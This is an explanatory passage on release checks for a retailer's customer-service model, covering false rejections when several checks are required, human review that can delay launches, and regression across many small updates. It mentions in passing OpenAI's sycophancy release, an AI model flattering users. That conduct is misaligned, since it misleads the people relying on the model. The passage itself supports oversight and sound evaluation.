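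Requiring a model to pass several checks will also reject some good models by chance. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent checks has only a 51% chance of passing all three. The retailer can reduce this problem by collecting more cases, which is better than removing the check that failed.

Some problems won't show up in any of these measures. After the sycophancy release, OpenAI committed to blocking launches when there is evidence of problems with a model's behaviour, including qualitative evidence, even if A/B results look good. The retailer could ask experienced customer-service staff to read a random sample of replies and let them delay a release.

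The retailer would make about 33 updates in a week if it made one every five hours. If each update lowered recovery by 0.2 points, comparing each version with the previous one would not detect the drops, but together they would lower recovery by more than 6 points. The engineers should therefore also keep one older version unchanged and regularly compare the latest model with it.
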